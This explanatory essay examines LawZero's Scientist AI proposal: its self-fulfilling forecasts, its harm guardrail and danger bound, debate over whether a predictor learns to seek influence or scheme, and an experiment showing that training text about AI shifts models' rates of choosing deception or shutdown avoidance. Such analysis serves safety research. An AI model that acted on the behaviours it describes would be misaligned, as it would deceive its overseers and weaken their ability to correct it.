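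Neither 80 nor 90 percent is in the smallest set. The 80 percent answer is unstable. Publishing 79 percent leads to slightly less than 79, and repeated corrections then lower the forecast to 10 percent, while publishing slightly more than 80 starts a rise to 90. Since the process begins at 40 percent, it never reaches either of these optimistic answers. Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant that must include every self-fulfilling value, which gives 10 to 90 percent.

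The designer's choice between these rules still affects the founder. Heitzig assumes that a wide range unsettles her and pulls her chance towards 40 percent. Publishing 10 to 90 percent then gives her a chance of about 41 percent. By the same formula, publishing 10 to 40 percent gives about 22 percent. Both are far below the 90 percent she would have had if the Scaffold had published 90.

If the target does not respond to the answer, f has the same value for every part of every set, and the smallest set contains only that value. An isolated target therefore always gets a single probability. A target that responds to the answer can also get one. If the founder's chance without an answer were 10 percent instead of 40, the smallest set would contain only 10 percent, although publishing 90 percent would still raise her chance to 90.

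### What the safety bound assumes

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much its release would raise the chance of a harm that the designers have specified. In LawZero's example, the question is whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and answering it has a 30 percent chance of causing harm. If the chance without an answer were 1 percent, the odds would rise from 1/99 to 3/7, a factor of about 42. The guardrail takes the natural logarithm of this factor, about 3.7, and withholds the answer if that value reaches a threshold.

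This check depends on the Predictor's own estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if publishing its answers, even with the guardrail, raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. If the harm is isolated from the answers, no Predictor is dangerous. Otherwise, their main theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

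To define R, they sort randomly initialized Predictors into bands with nearly the same loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions. If the dangerous share is at most C × R in every band, it is at most C × R overall. The real question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1 percent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be

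0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. A neural network's errors are often far from independent, and a single tendency to underestimate psychological harm could produce all 10,000 errors at once. They recognize that dangerous Predictors may be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the loss. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but they cannot directly compute either number.

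The theory also bases its measure of danger on the probabilities in Pₙ, which may be wrong about the real world. It separately assumes that a perfect Predictor with this guardrail would be safe. Checking each answer does not guarantee safety, because small increases in risk can add up. The bound does not cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse by people, agents built around the Predictor, or deployments in which several Predictors interact.

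### Doubts about the training condition

Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm. The LessWrong essay *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* questions this kind of inference for predictors in general. It argues that a model general enough to predict very well may learn to use any available means to predict better, which after deployment include influencing people. As with the oracle trained on past share prices, the training score might not reveal whether a model has learned to do this.

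A commenter replied that training improves a model gradually. An imperfect version of this model would sometimes try to influence the world during training, which would make it less accurate, so training would remove the tendency. The commenter added that a model that predicts well in training and crashes afterwards would get the same score as a scheming model, so a perfect score is no reason to expect scheming in particular. The essay's author answered that a weaker model would not yet know how to exploit its influence, so it would have no such attempts to unlearn. Neither side had experimental evidence. The essay's objection still identifies a gap in the argument for Scientist AI, because a training process can give no reward for influence and yet produce a model that seeks it.

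In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, the 2025 paper that introduced Scientist AI, one commenter thought the proposal distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems, since a model that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays its top-rated moves. Another commenter defended the approach as a matter of degree, arguing that a system scored directly on its answers is much less likely to become a powerful agent than one trained for years to raise a company's share price, which almost certainly would. A further reply warned that training without feedback from outcomes may need more computing power to reach the same ability, which could bring back some agency.

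The argument from degree is a reason to prefer this training to training on outcomes, but it does not give a value for C. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one layer of protection and would add partly independent checks around it.

### The path through the next dataset

The missing arrow protects a Predictor's training from its own answers, but not its successor's:

deployed answer → world and published text → next dataset → successor.

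If publishing a 10 percent forecast causes the start-up to fail, the failure is a true record that may enter the next dataset. The first Predictor is not updated on this result, so the failure does not reward its forecast, but its successor learns from data that the forecast has influenced. If each successor learned only the latest success rate of similar start-ups, the forecasts could fall from 40 percent to 31, then 23, and so on, as in repeated retraining of a credit model. A successor that had learned the whole table of possible forecasts and the chance of success after publishing each one would avoid this drift, because changing the forecast does not change the table.

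Developers could also reintroduce the forbidden signal themselves by keeping the training methods whose forecasts came true after release and abandoning the rest. This would favor methods that produce self-fulfilling forecasts, even if each Predictor learned from a fixed dataset. LawZero's design rules out letting deployment results influence the choice of future Predictors, but developers who want to learn from experience may find this rule hard to follow.

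Forecasts about AI can affect their target more directly, because AI systems learn from text that includes those forecasts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about how AI behaves affects the behavior of models trained on it. They trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). One model learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two also learned from synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

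They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each offering a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. They based one scenario on *AI 2027*, a published forecast of AI development in which an AI works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any further training as assistants.

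| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers set the training text themselves, so this is direct evidence of a path from text to behavior. The evidence is stronger for good behavior than for bad. The added documents covered the situations in the article scenarios but not those in the textbook scenarios. Documents about good behavior helped in both, while documents about bad behavior made no difference in the textbook scenarios. Each condition had only one full training run, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the smaller effects.

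After further training as an assistant, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 34 percent of the article scenarios, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on additional examples of good behavior. The model trained with added documents about bad behavior had earlier done worse than the one trained on ordinary text, but now did better.

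A single forecast would have a much smaller effect, if any. The researchers added about 5.5 billion tokens to the training data of each of the two models, far more than any one publication contains. The models were also small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is easier than carrying out a deception. The experiment therefore shows that large amounts of text can influence AI behavior, but not how much one published forecast would change it.

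LawZero defends against this route with contextualization, which attributes claims in the training data to their sources. The Predictor learns from a record that a particular author wrote "AI systems will deceive their developers" on a particular date, rather than from the bare claim. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the plain text might repeat them, while one trained on attributed claims would learn more about the people making them.

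Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm. The experiment by Tice and colleagues does not test contextualization, because their models learned from plain text. A direct test would be to train one model on the documents they added, unchanged, and another on the same documents with every claim attributed to its source.
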